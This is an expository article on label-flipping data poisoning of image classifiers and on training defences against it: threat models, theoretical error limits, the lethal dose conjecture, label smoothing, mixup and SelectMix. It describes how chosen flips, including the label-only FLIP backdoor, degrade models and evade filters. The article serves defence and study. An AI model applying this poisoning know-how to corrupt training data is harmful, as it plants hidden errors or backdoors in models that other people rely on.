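# Training models that resist poisoned labels: changes to the dataset, architecture, loss function and optimiser

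## Poisoned labels and the parts of training that can be changed

Label poisoning is an attack in which someone changes the labels in a training set so that a model trained on it makes errors that suit the attacker. It is a type of data poisoning, and many other types also alter the training inputs. When an attacker changes only the labels, inspecting the inputs alone does not reveal the attack. Some defenders try to find and remove the bad labels. Others keep the whole dataset and change how the model trains on it, so that a limited number of bad labels does limited harm. Much of what this second group uses comes from statistical work on accidental labelling errors, and a method that handles those well can still fail against deliberate ones.

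### How a classifier learns from labels

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that pair an input with a label. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 small training photographs, each labelled with one of ten classes, such as truck, deer, dog or cat. Each class has 5,000 photographs. A neural network computes a score for each class from a photograph's pixels, and a function called softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model predicts the class with the highest probability. The scores depend on the network's parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts.

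A loss function measures how badly the probabilities fit the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which each parameter would have to move to lower the loss (the gradient) and moves it a little way. For one example the step is

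θ ← θ − a · ∇L( f(x; θ), y )

where θ stands for the parameters, x for the input, y for its label, f for the network, L for the loss and a for the step size. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data in batches of 256, which comes to about 39,000 such steps.

A well-trained model might give a truck photograph a probability of 0.99 for truck and 0.001 for deer. With the right label, the loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If someone has changed the label to deer, the loss is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the labelled class's score has a size of one minus that class's probability, so it is 0.01 for the correct label and 0.999 for the wrong one, about a hundred times as large. Early in training, when the model might give each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the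 gradient is 0.9 whichever label is used. As the model improves, more of its remaining training signal comes from labels that contradict it. This helps to correct the model's mistakes, but it does harm when the label is wrong. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, point out that deep networks can also memorise poisoned examples without losing much accuracy on the rest.

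### Label flips and four kinds of label error

A label flip replaces a training example's correct label with a wrong one and leaves the input unchanged. The flip budget is the largest number of labels the attacker can change, written as a count, k, or as a share of the dataset, η (eta). The running example is CIFAR-10 with an attacker who controls up to 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels, so k = 1,000 and η = 2%. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) found that 1,000 well-chosen flips are enough for a serious attack. Even this small share of flipped labels can outweigh the correct ones under cross-entropy loss. If the model were as confident about all 50,000 images as about the truck above, the 49,000 correct labels would together push with a force of 490 and the 1,000 flipped ones with a force of 999.

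The simplest model of wrong labels is symmetric noise, in which each label has the same chance η of being wrong and every wrong class is equally likely. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of a true class and a wrong one, so 1,000 symmetric errors would put about 11 in each pair. In class-conditional noise, the chances depend on the true class, so dogs may be mislabelled as cats more often than as trucks. The entry in row i and column j of a transition matrix T is the probability that an example of class i is labelled j. According to *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), class-conditional errors are common in crowdsourced image labelling, where workers mix up classes that look alike.

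With input-dependent noise, some members of a class are more likely to be mislabelled than others. A blurred dog is more likely to be labelled a cat than a sharp one is, and a hard medical scan is more likely to get a wrong diagnosis than an easy one. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produced such errors by degrading images and letting a pool of classifiers label the results. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for training on noisy labels, failed in ways that did not appear at comparable error rates when the mistakes came from poor labellers, so the rate η alone does not determine how hard a set of wrong labels is to withstand.

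Adversarial label noise follows no probability model, because an attacker chooses which labels to flip and may first study the inputs, the model and the defence. This violates assumptions that even the more permissive statistical work needs. For example, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion* considers two classes and requires that, for every input, the probabilities of mislabelling each class as the other sum to less than one, so that the recorded label still carries some information about the true one. An attacker who decides to flip an example's label does so with certainty, so the condition fails for that example.

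The attacker can also concentrate the flips on one class. If all 1,000 flips in the CIFAR-10 budget relabelled trucks as deer, they would corrupt 20% of the truck class while the overall error rate stayed at 2%. Dey and Islam found a similar pattern in one attack with a budget of 1,500 flips. It changed the labels of 1,297 truck photographs, when about 150 would be expected by chance, and 1,209 of the new labels were deer. This concentration resulted from the attack's search for effective flips, not from any requirement in its design.

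### What the attacker is after

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by their goal. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on all kinds of input. For instance, an attacker who reports every legitimate message as spam may cause a spam filter to block ordinary mail, so that its owner has to switch it off. Measuring accuracy on clean test data reveals such an attack.

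A targeted attack changes predictions only for chosen inputs or a chosen subgroup, so it may have little effect on overall accuracy. Cinà and colleagues mention a real case in which extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels tagged "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search results for that phrase.

In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a faint wave pattern laid over a photograph, and then predicts the class that the attacker picked. Attackers usually add the trigger to some training images and relabel them, which requires control of the images as well as the labels. Jha and colleagues showed with FLIP that changing labels alone can create a backdoor, which researchers had long assumed was impossible with clean images. FLIP looks for clean images whose changed labels move the model's parameters in nearly the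 same direction as images with the trigger would. With the 1,000 flips of the running case, it succeeded on 99.4% of triggered test images. Ordinary accuracy fell by 1.8%, which a defender could easily attribute to chance or a poor training run.

### Support vector machines and the first label attacks

Early work on label attacks studied the support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier than a neural network. An SVM separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible to the examples on either side. Its loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the label and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. An example far enough on the correct side of the boundary has zero loss and does not affect where the boundary lies. The examples that do affect it are called support vectors, and they lie at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the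 wrong side. An SVM can learn a curved boundary by using a kernel K, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. It then scores a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the support vectors, f(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b. Flipping a label can turn an example deep inside one class, which had no effect on the boundary, into a support vector for the other class. These ideas matter beyond SVMs because a very wide neural network trains much like a kernel method, and several proofs of robustness rely on that similarity.

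Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) wrote *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* with spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind, whose opponents have good reason to corrupt the training data. They proposed a rule of thumb for choosing harmful label flips and a defence that corrects the kernel matrix, which holds the similarity between every pair of training examples.

A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* framed the attacker's task as two nested optimisation problems. The attacker looks for the flips, within a budget, that maximise test error, but that error depends on the classifier the defender trains on the flipped labels. An exact search is impractical because choosing the best 20 flips among 300 examples means comparing more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. The researchers stopped an exhaustive search after a month.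 Their approximate method, ALFA, looks for labels that strongly contradict the original classifier's predictions but fully match those of the poisoned classifier. It alternates between fitting a classifier to the current flips and choosing better flips for that classifier, and takes about three seconds on 300 examples.

Chosen flips did far more damage than random ones. In one test on artificial data, Xiao and colleagues flipped 20 of 100 training labels for an SVM with a curved boundary. Random flips raised its error from 3.2% to 4.0%, while flips chosen by ALFA raised it to 32.4%. On many of ten real datasets, 20 chosen flips among 200 examples raised the error to 50%, the same as random guessing. They also attacked the defence of Biggio and colleagues, which held up against random flips but still suffered badly from chosen ones. The training sets were tiny, though, and for curved boundaries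 the share of flips needed to ruin the classifier rose with the number of examples (on one dataset from 1.4% at 100 examples to 3.9% at 300). The percentages therefore do not carry over to 50,000 images, but a defence tested only on random errors may still fail against chosen ones at that scale.

### Who can change labels today

Few organisations label their own data. ImageNet, the dataset behind much of modern computer vision, holds more than 14 million images that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled for small fees. Jha and colleagues observe that these workers are anonymous and make many honest mistakes, so colluding annotators could hide deliberately wrong labels among the honest mistakes.

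Developers of language models buy human judgements in a similar way, often through agencies. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors, and reports that several people hired to review ChatGPT prompts and help train OpenAI's models lost the work after using AI tools to do it. When this happens, the client receives labels from a source it never chose, even though the workers are taking a shortcut rather than sabotaging the data. An agency can also alter a whole delivery of labels, while a single annotator can alter only a small part.

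Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher", so whoever owns or has tampered with the teacher decides every label. An attacker in this position has more freedom than an annotator, because a teacher usually supplies a full set of probabilities for each input rather than a single class name. A limit on the number of flipped labels therefore doesn't describe this kind of attack well.

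### Filtering the data or changing the training

Cinà and colleagues distinguish training data sanitisation, which removes or repairs suspicious examples before training, from robust training, which alters the training procedure to limit their effect. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a repair method that compares each training example with its nearest neighbours and, if enough of them share another label, adopts that label. With 20% of the labels flipped, the test error of an undefended linear classifier grew between 2.8 and 6 times on three datasets, and the repair brought it back nearly to normal. The training sets had only 100 examples each, and the defender needed a small trusted set to tune the method.

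Subtle attacks are harder to filter out without discarding a lot of data. Dey and Islam tested filters on label-only backdoors with 1,500 flipped labels. SPECTRE, an established filter that examines the internal features of a model trained on the poisoned labels, stopped the truck-to-deer attack but deleted 20% of every class, about 10,000 images in total. Their own check, which used features from a public image model that had not been trained on the labels, deleted only 6%, with better accuracy and a lower success rate for the attacker. On three pairs of more similar classes, about a quarter of the attack still survived, and beyond a certain point catching more of the flips no longer reduced the attacker's success. Filtering is clearly worth doing when good independent features exist, but the flips it misses still go into training, and how much damage they do depends on the training procedure.

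A defender can change that procedure in four places, and each corresponds to a term in the update step given earlier.

- The data, x and y. The defender keeps every example but replaces its hard label with a softer target, such as 0.9 for the recorded class and the remainder spread over the others, or blends examples together.
- The architecture, f. An extra layer, for instance, can model how true classes turn into recorded ones, so that the rest of the network does not have to fit the errors.
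- The loss function, L. A loss other than cross-entropy can shrink the push of 0.999 that a confident model receives from a wrong label.
- The optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes. It can cap the influence of any one example or stop before the network has memorised the flips.

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of methods for label noise, divides the field slightly differently. It puts regularisation (any measure that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely) in its own group, and it includes sample selection, which is closer to filtering. Some defences change the training procedure as a whole. Adversarial training simulates label attacks while the model learns, and voting schemes train many models on separate parts of the data, so that one flipped label can affect only one model.

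## Setting the threat and finding the limits of any defence

### Writing down the threat

A claim that a training method resists poisoned labels means little unless its author specifies the attacker. A threat statement describes which labels the attacker can change, how many, what they know and what they want.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes the share of labels the attacker can access from the share of those that the attacker may change. The product of the two is the overall flip budget. An annotator who labels 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and falsifies a fifth of them makes 1,000 flips, as does an attacker who can access every label but changes only one in fifty. For the same total number of flips, wider access could do more damage in the paper's experiments, presumably because it gives the attacker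 more labels to choose from.

*The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) lists four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four and a grey-box attacker knows some of them. A black-box attacker has to collect similar data, train a substitute model and plan the attack on that. Assuming a white-box attacker is safest, because a guarantee that holds against a well-informed attacker also holds against a less informed one.

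An attacker's goal may be to lower overall accuracy, cause errors on chosen inputs or plant a backdoor. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi add the goal of steering the model's parameters towards values picked in advance. Their attacker chooses new labels to flip in every round of training. This assumption fits systems where many computers contribute data during training, but not an annotator, who has to choose which labels to flip before training starts.

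A threat statement for the running example could therefore read as follows. The attacker sees all 50,000 images and their correct labels, and knows the architecture, loss, optimiser and defence. Before training starts, they may change any 1,000 labels to any class, but they cannot alter, add or remove images. They want either to lower overall accuracy or to make the model fail on a subgroup of their choice.

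### Two cases that look the same

Against this attacker, some damage is unavoidable. Suppose that 2,000 of the training images, or 4% of the data (2η), show small animals that might be dogs or cats and can only be told apart by their labels. If they are all dogs, the attacker can relabel a random 1,000 as cats, and if they are all cats, the attacker can relabel a random 1,000 as dogs. Either way, the defender receives 2,000 images with 1,000 labels of each kind, scattered at random. No training method can distinguish the two cases, whatever its loss function, architecture or computing power.

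In general, let f₀ and f₁ be two labelling rules that disagree on a region holding 2η of the data, and let h be the trained model. On any input in the region, h can agree with at most one of the rules, so

error(h, f₀) + error(h, f₁) ≥ 2η

and at least one of the two errors is η or more. In the running example that is 2% of all images, or half of the disputed group.

The argument comes from Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*. For problems with two classes, Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that a learner can achieve an error rate arbitrarily close to η if it has enough data and can randomise its answers. A learner that always gives the same answer to the same input can guarantee only 2η, because the disputed region might be a single recurring input, on which a fixed answer is either always right or always wrong. A collection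 of distinct photographs contains no such input, and Blanc showed that fixed answers then do about as well as random ones.

Groups of fewer than 1,000 images are more vulnerable. In a group of 800, for example, the attacker can relabel every image and still have 200 flips left. Every image in the group then has the same wrong label, and a model that relies on these labels misclassifies the entire group, although its overall error rises by only 1.6 percentage points.

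This argument assumes that the defender has no reason to prefer one rule to the other. A few trusted labels for the disputed animals would provide a reason, as would features from an independent source that place them clearly among the dogs. A model too simple to separate the group from the rest of its class would also be harder to poison. A defence that changes only the training procedure has to rely on an assumption of this kind, which makes some labellings more plausible than others.

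### Why averaging works against random errors

Random errors are much easier to withstand. With symmetric noise and K classes, a label is correct with probability 1 − η and takes each particular wrong value with probability η/(K − 1). The correct class remains the most common label as long as 1 − η > η/(K − 1), which simplifies to

η < (K − 1)/K

With ten classes, the limit is 90%. At a rate of 2%, about 40 of the 2,000 disputed animals would get wrong labels, four or five for each wrong class, and 1,960 would get correct ones. Even at 80%, there would be about 400 correct labels and about 178 for each wrong class. More data makes the correct class's lead more certain, because independent errors spread evenly across the wrong classes. An attacker who controls a fixed share of the labels can flip more of them as the dataset grows and concentrate all the flips in one place, so more data never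 breaks the tie.

Olmin and Lindsten (2022) showed in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* that, with K classes, the error rate may even vary from input to input, provided that it stays below (K − 1)/K everywhere and the wrong classes are equally likely. Their result assumes unlimited data, and a network trained on finite data can still memorise its wrong labels. Noise also lowers the network's confidence. At 80% noise, a network that fitted the label frequencies perfectly would give the correct class a probability of only 0.2.

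The classical proof for two classes is by Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. It requires a finite list of N candidate rules, one of them correct, and a chance η below one half that each label is wrong, independently of the input and of all other labels. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule with true error d disagrees with a noisy label at the rate

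d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule therefore disagrees with the labels at the rate η, and any rule with an error above ε disagrees at a rate at least ε(1 − 2η) higher. Enough examples will reveal that gap. The number of examples needed in Angluin and Laird's proof grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so raising the noise from 2% to 40% multiplies it by about 23. It grows only with the logarithm of N. However, finding the best rule can take impractically long, even for some very simple kinds of rule.

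Angluin and Laird also showed that the method can fail when the error rate depends on the input. For example, a dataset might contain two inputs, both truly positive. One makes up 10% of the data and has wrong labels 60% of the time, while the other makes up 90% and has wrong labels 48% of the time. The average error rate is 49.2%, which is below one half, but most labels for the rarer input are wrong. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that calls the rarer input negative disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner chooses the wrong rule. An attacker can cause the same failure by concentrating flips on a small group.

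Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allowed the two classes to have different error rates, ρ₊ for positive examples and ρ₋ for negative ones. The flips must still be independent, the two rates must sum to less than one, and the learner must know them. It then replaces a bounded loss ℓ(t, y), where t is the model's score and y the label, with

ℓ̃(t, y) = [ (1 − ρ₋ᵧ) ℓ(t, y) − ρᵧ ℓ(t, −y) ] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

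where ρᵧ is the error rate of class y and ρ₋ᵧ that of the other class. Averaged over the random flips, the new loss equals the original loss on the correct label. Suppose that ρ₊ is 0.3 and ρ₋ is 0.1, and consider a positive example. It keeps its label with probability 0.7 and contributes (0.9ℓ₊ − 0.3ℓ₋)/0.6, where ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the losses for a positive and a negative label. Otherwise it contributes (0.7ℓ₋ − 0.1ℓ₊)/0.6. The average is exactly ℓ₊. With enough data, the learner therefore does nearly as well as the best model of its type would on clean labels.

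Natarajan and colleagues introduce noisy labels as ones that an adversary has deliberately corrupted, but their theorem does not cover an adversary who chooses which examples to mislabel. If a dataset has 5,000 dogs and someone relabels 1,000 of a group of 1,200 similar ones as cats, the error rate across all the dogs is 20%, and a learner given that rate will correct for it. But only 17% of the group is still labelled dog, and the correction raises the estimated share of dogs to just 21%, so the model still learns that these animals are cats.

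### How the limit depends on the attacker's powers

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an attacker who can change inputs as well as labels. Each example falls into the attacker's hands with probability η, and the attacker, who has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, may replace it with anything. The learner has to keep its error below ε on positive and on negative examples, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Kearns and Li proved that this is possible only if

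η < ε/(1 + ε)

The only condition on the candidate rules is very weak. The list must contain two rules, A and B, for which some inputs are positive under both, some under neither, some under A alone and some under B alone. Even with unlimited data, a learner can reach 90% accuracy only if the attacker controls less than about 9% of the examples.

The proof again uses two cases that look the same to the learner. Let u be an input that is positive only under A, and w one that is positive only under B. If A is correct, let u make up a share ε of the positive examples, and let the attacker insert w at every opportunity. The learner then sees u at the rate (1 − η)ε and w at the rate η. If B is correct, u and w swap roles. The two streams are identical when η = (1 − η)ε, which gives the limit above. A similar construction hides the difference among the negative examples.

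Blanc worked out the lowest error a learner can guarantee against several kinds of attacker. The table applies the results to a rate of 2%, for two classes and unlimited data.

| Attacker | Who picks the corrupted examples | What changes | Fixed answers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Chance | Inputs and labels | 2.04% | 1.02% |
| Nasty | The attacker, after seeing all the data | Inputs and labels | 4% | 3% |
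| Label-only | The attacker, after seeing all the data | Labels | 4% | 2% |

An attacker gains more from choosing which examples to corrupt than from being able to alter their inputs. One who changes only labels, but chooses which ones, can force about twice the error of one who changes both the inputs and the labels of randomly selected examples.

A learner can reach these figures only if it has enough data for the complexity of its rules. Blanc measures complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For a network able to memorise any labelling of 50,000 images, this is at least 50,000, and the theorems would require far more images than CIFAR-10 has. The floor of η still applies to such a network, but these results don't guarantee that the network can reach it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025)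 draws the same distinction: many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when label errors are random and their rate is clearly below one half, but when the errors are adversarial, their rate is roughly a lower limit on the learner's own error.

### The lethal dose conjecture

These limits concern error over all inputs. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) asked how much poison it takes to spoil the prediction on one input. Let n be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify that input reliably. They conjectured that with N training examples, no defence can withstand more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones, and that beyond this an attacker can make the prediction no better than a random guess. Intuitively, if one example in n is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will usually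 contain some poison.

With 50,000 images, an input that takes 500 clean examples to learn could withstand on the order of 100 poisoned ones, and one that takes 50 could withstand on the order of 1,000. These figures indicate only a rough scale because the constant is unknown.

Wang and colleagues support the conjecture by generalising the argument about dogs and cats. The total variation distance δ between two data distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. A learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the distributions apart, and an attacker needs about δN changes to make one look like the other. If two rules label 4% of inputs differently, δ is 0.04. Only one image in 25 then distinguishes the rules, on average, and the attacker needs 2,000 changes to turn one case into the other, or 1,000 to bring either to the midpoint.

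They also proved the conjecture for some idealised problems. In one, the learner already has perfect features that sort the inputs into k groups and only has to learn which label belongs to which group, which takes on the order of k examples. An attacker can defeat it by swapping two labels throughout the data, which for CIFAR-10 would take 10,000 flips. In another, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner must memorise each one, so the attacker only has to relabel the copies of the target. Real datasets lie in between, and the more a model can carry over from one example to another, the more flips it can withstand. Wang and colleagues applied this idea by altering training images in ways that helped models learn from less data, which doubled the number of poisoned examples that a voting defence could provably withstand on CIFAR-10.

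The conjecture assumes an attacker who can insert and remove examples. A label flip amounts to removing an image and inserting it again with a different label, so an attacker limited to flips has less freedom and may need a larger dose. The conjecture can also exaggerate the threat to overall accuracy. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that it treats each test input separately, while the poison that spoils one prediction may not affect another. An attacker with enough poison to spoil any single prediction may therefore be unable to spoil them all at once.

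### Counting the flips behind one prediction

For linear classifiers, which predict from the sign of a weighted sum w·x + b, researchers can measure how robust individual predictions are to poisoned labels. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest label flips that would let a linear classifier fit all the training labels and give a test input the attacker's chosen class. Their attacker knows that the victim trains a linear classifier, but not the loss or training procedure. The minimum number of flips equals the smallest number of training examples that a linear classifier must misclassify to give the test input that class.

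Gupta and colleagues proved that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. They instead computed lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solved each part exactly and added up the results. For the upper bound, they added many copies of the test input with the desired label, trained a classifier and counted the original examples it got wrong.

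In a set of about 1,400 handwritten digits, flipping two training labels was enough to make a linear classifier read a "0" as a "4". Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound on the flips needed to change a prediction ranged from about 1% to about 32% of the training labels. The lower bounds were much weaker. On census data with 80,136 training examples, the upper bound averaged 2,542 flips and the lower bound 87, and for most test inputs the lower bound was zero, which gives no guarantee of robustness.

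The attacks that flipped the fewest labels were the least reliable. Gupta and colleagues made the flips and trained new classifiers on the altered labels. On the five datasets where they flipped about 4% of the labels or less, the test input received the class the attacker wanted only 17% to 55% of the time. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on eight datasets, where they flipped between 13% and 32% of the labels. Their definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and ordinary training may produce a different one. The small upper bounds therefore indicate where a prediction might be fragile, but they don't establish that an attacker can change it with so few flips.

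### What a guarantee can cover

A guarantee of average accuracy limits the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong. All the errors could still fall on one subgroup, and the guarantee does not cover inputs that ordinary data never contains, such as photographs with a backdoor trigger. The FLIP backdoor of Jha and colleagues reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by 1.8 percentage points. That is less than the 2% loss that no defence can rule out in the worst case, so even the best possible guarantee of this kind would not exclude the backdoor.

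A certificate is a guarantee that no attack within the flip budget can change the model's answer to a particular input. It can protect a member of a small subgroup, but the protected answer may have been wrong to begin with. A certificate for a clean photograph does not cover the same photograph with a trigger added, so the defender has to compute one for each input as it arrives.

A guarantee on the trained parameters limits how far the attacker can move them from the values that clean labels would have produced. If a linear classifier's weights move from w to w′ and its bias stays the same, the score of an input x changes by at most ‖w − w′‖ · ‖x‖. The prediction therefore cannot change if the score's absolute value is larger than that, whether or not x contains a trigger. Parameters are a poorer guide to the behaviour of a deep network, because reordering its hidden units changes the parameters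 without changing any prediction.

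## Changing the labels and the training examples without discarding data

A defender can change the labels and training examples without changing the network, the loss function or the optimiser. The mildest methods treat all 50,000 examples alike and do not try to find the flipped labels. Others estimate which labels are wrong and rewrite or ignore them, which is close to filtering. All of these methods need correct labels to outnumber wrong ones among similar images, and an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can prevent that.

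Two attacks on the running example both use the whole budget to relabel dogs as cats, and differ only in which dogs they relabel. The scattered attack picks 1,000 of the 5,000 dogs at random, so about 20% of each kind of dog is mislabelled. The clustered attack, described earlier, picks all 1,000 from a group of 1,200 similar dogs, so 83% of that group is mislabelled.

### Label smoothing

Ordinary training asks the network to give the recorded class a probability of 1. No finite scores achieve that, so the network can always lower its loss by becoming more confident. Label smoothing replaces the usual target y, which is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, with

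y′ = (1 − r) · y + r/K

where K is the number of classes and r is the smoothing rate. With ten classes and a rate of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the recorded class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly these probabilities, which puts the score of the recorded class ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, above the rest. If the network goes further, the gradient pulls the score back down.

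Label smoothing barely weakens the effect of a single flipped label. For the truck relabelled as a deer, it reduces the wrong label's pull on a confident model only from 0.999 to 0.909. Any benefit has to come from restraining the network throughout training.

*Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to expect that smoothing could either help or harm training on noisy labels. It could help because it keeps the network from becoming overconfident about any one label, including the wrong ones. It could harm because it is equivalent, on average, to adding symmetric noise to every label. Smoothing also looks like the reverse of the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, which under symmetric noise subtracts a multiple of the loss summed over all classes, while smoothing adds one.

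Lukasik and colleagues found that, with 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network from 80.4% to 84.0%. On the mislabelled training images of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the network without smoothing reproduced the wrong label for 17.9% of images and predicted the true class for 39.9%. With a rate of 0.2, these figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. They suggest that smoothing works by shrinking the network's weights, though they could prove this effect only for linear models.

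Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, argued that smoothing becomes harmful as noise increases, because random errors already soften the labels. Among many similar images with an error rate of ε, the average label looks as if someone had smoothed it at a rate of Kε/(K − 1). If r* is the best rate for clean labels, the defender should therefore choose r so that

(1 − r) · (1 − Kε/(K − 1)) = 1 − r*

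With ten classes and r* = 0.1, the right smoothing rate is about 0.08 at 2% label noise, zero at 9% and −0.16 at 20%. A negative rate sets the target for the recorded class above 1 and the targets for the other classes below 0, which makes the network more confident.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. At 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues measured 75.3% accuracy without smoothing, 74.2% with a smoothing rate of 0.4 and 77.4% with a rate of −6. At 20% noise, however, their best positive and best negative rates both gave 88.9%, compared with 85.1% without smoothing. The formula averages over all the random errors, but a real network can memorise the particular errors in its training set, which smoothing may help prevent.

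At the running example's rate of 2%, both papers support mild positive smoothing, and newer work uses similar rates. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026), which graded the difficulty of sentences in several languages, found that a smoothing rate of 0.1 worked best and that rates of 0.15 or more made predictions worse. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a variant called label relaxation, in which the loss is zero once the model gives all classes other than the labelled one a combined probability below a set threshold, such as 0.1. A flipped label still produces a large loss when the model is confident of the true class.

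Smoothing never changes which label is the most common among similar images. If a network matched the smoothed label frequencies exactly, it would give dogs in the scattered attack a probability of 0.73 for dog and 0.19 for cat. In the clustered attack, it would give the targeted group 0.76 for cat and 0.16 for dog. Smaller weights might help if they kept the network from telling that group apart from other dogs, because the 80% of dogs with correct labels would then outnumber those with flipped labels. Neither paper tested flips chosen by an attacker, and Wei and colleagues' formula holds only for random errors.

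A defender can also add the random noise directly. Gündel and Maier (2019), in *Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise*, trained a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays and flipped each label with a probability of 25%, afresh in every pass over the data. On average, this has the same effect as a target of 0.75 for the recorded class. They measured the probability that the detector would rank a random patient with tuberculosis above one without it. When 30% of the labels were wrong, the extra flips raised it from 0.809 to 0.918, but they gave no benefit at 10%. The whole collection had only 800 images, and the results did not decline steadily with noise, so chance may have played a large part. (Other defences choose the extra flips to be as harmful as possible, or use random relabelling to prove that a prediction is safe.)

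### Mixup and SelectMix

Mixup trains the network on blends of two randomly chosen examples, with their labels blended in the same proportion:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each blend uses a new random weight λ between 0 and 1. If a truck image with the flipped label "deer" has a weight of 0.7 and a frog image has a weight of 0.3, the target is 0.7 deer and 0.3 frog.

In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) blended each image with a different partner, and in a different proportion, each time it appeared in training. They expected this to make wrong labels harder to memorise. To test it, they replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. An ordinary network eventually reproduced 99.7% of the random labels and misclassified 16.6% of the test images. A network trained with mixup reproduced 14% of the random labels and misclassified 6.4% of the test images.

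Mixup relies on label errors being scattered, as these were. An image's randomly chosen partner gives no information about whether its label is right, and blending doesn't change the balance of labels within a group. In the clustered attack, five out of six blends that contain a dog from the targeted group still train the network to label the dog's part of the picture as a cat.

Results for mixup are inconsistent at high noise rates, even when the errors are random. *SelectMix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which mixup lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12 percentage points with 40% symmetric noise. In the paper's own test at that rate, mixup raised accuracy at the end of training from 64.9% to 69.5%. On handwritten digits with half the labels wrong, however, it lowered final accuracy from 99.3% to 71.2%.

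SelectMix tries to blend images only where blending should help. It splits the training data into several parts and predicts the labels of each part with a network trained on the others, so an image's own label doesn't influence its prediction. If the prediction matches the recorded label, SelectMix trains on the image unblended. Otherwise, it blends the image with one from the predicted class and divides the target between the recorded and predicted labels. (One equation in the paper takes the second image from the recorded class instead.) A truck labelled as a deer but predicted to be a truck would have, on average, a target of half deer and half truck.

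The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at the end of training. The last two columns use labels from human annotators, including their real mistakes.

| Method | 20% symmetric noise | 40% noise between similar classes | Human labels, 17% wrong | Human labels, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 62.5 |
| Mixup | 87.0 | 81.9 | 87.4 | 68.3 |
| Relabelling by prediction, then mixup | 91.9 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
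| SelectMix | 92.5 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 90.2 |

Most of SelectMix's improvement over mixup comes from the predicted labels, since replacing every recorded label with the predicted one and then using ordinary mixup does nearly as well. At 80% symmetric noise, where the predictions are presumably poor, SelectMix reached at most 44.4%, while plain mixup reached 56.9% before the model began to memorise wrong labels.

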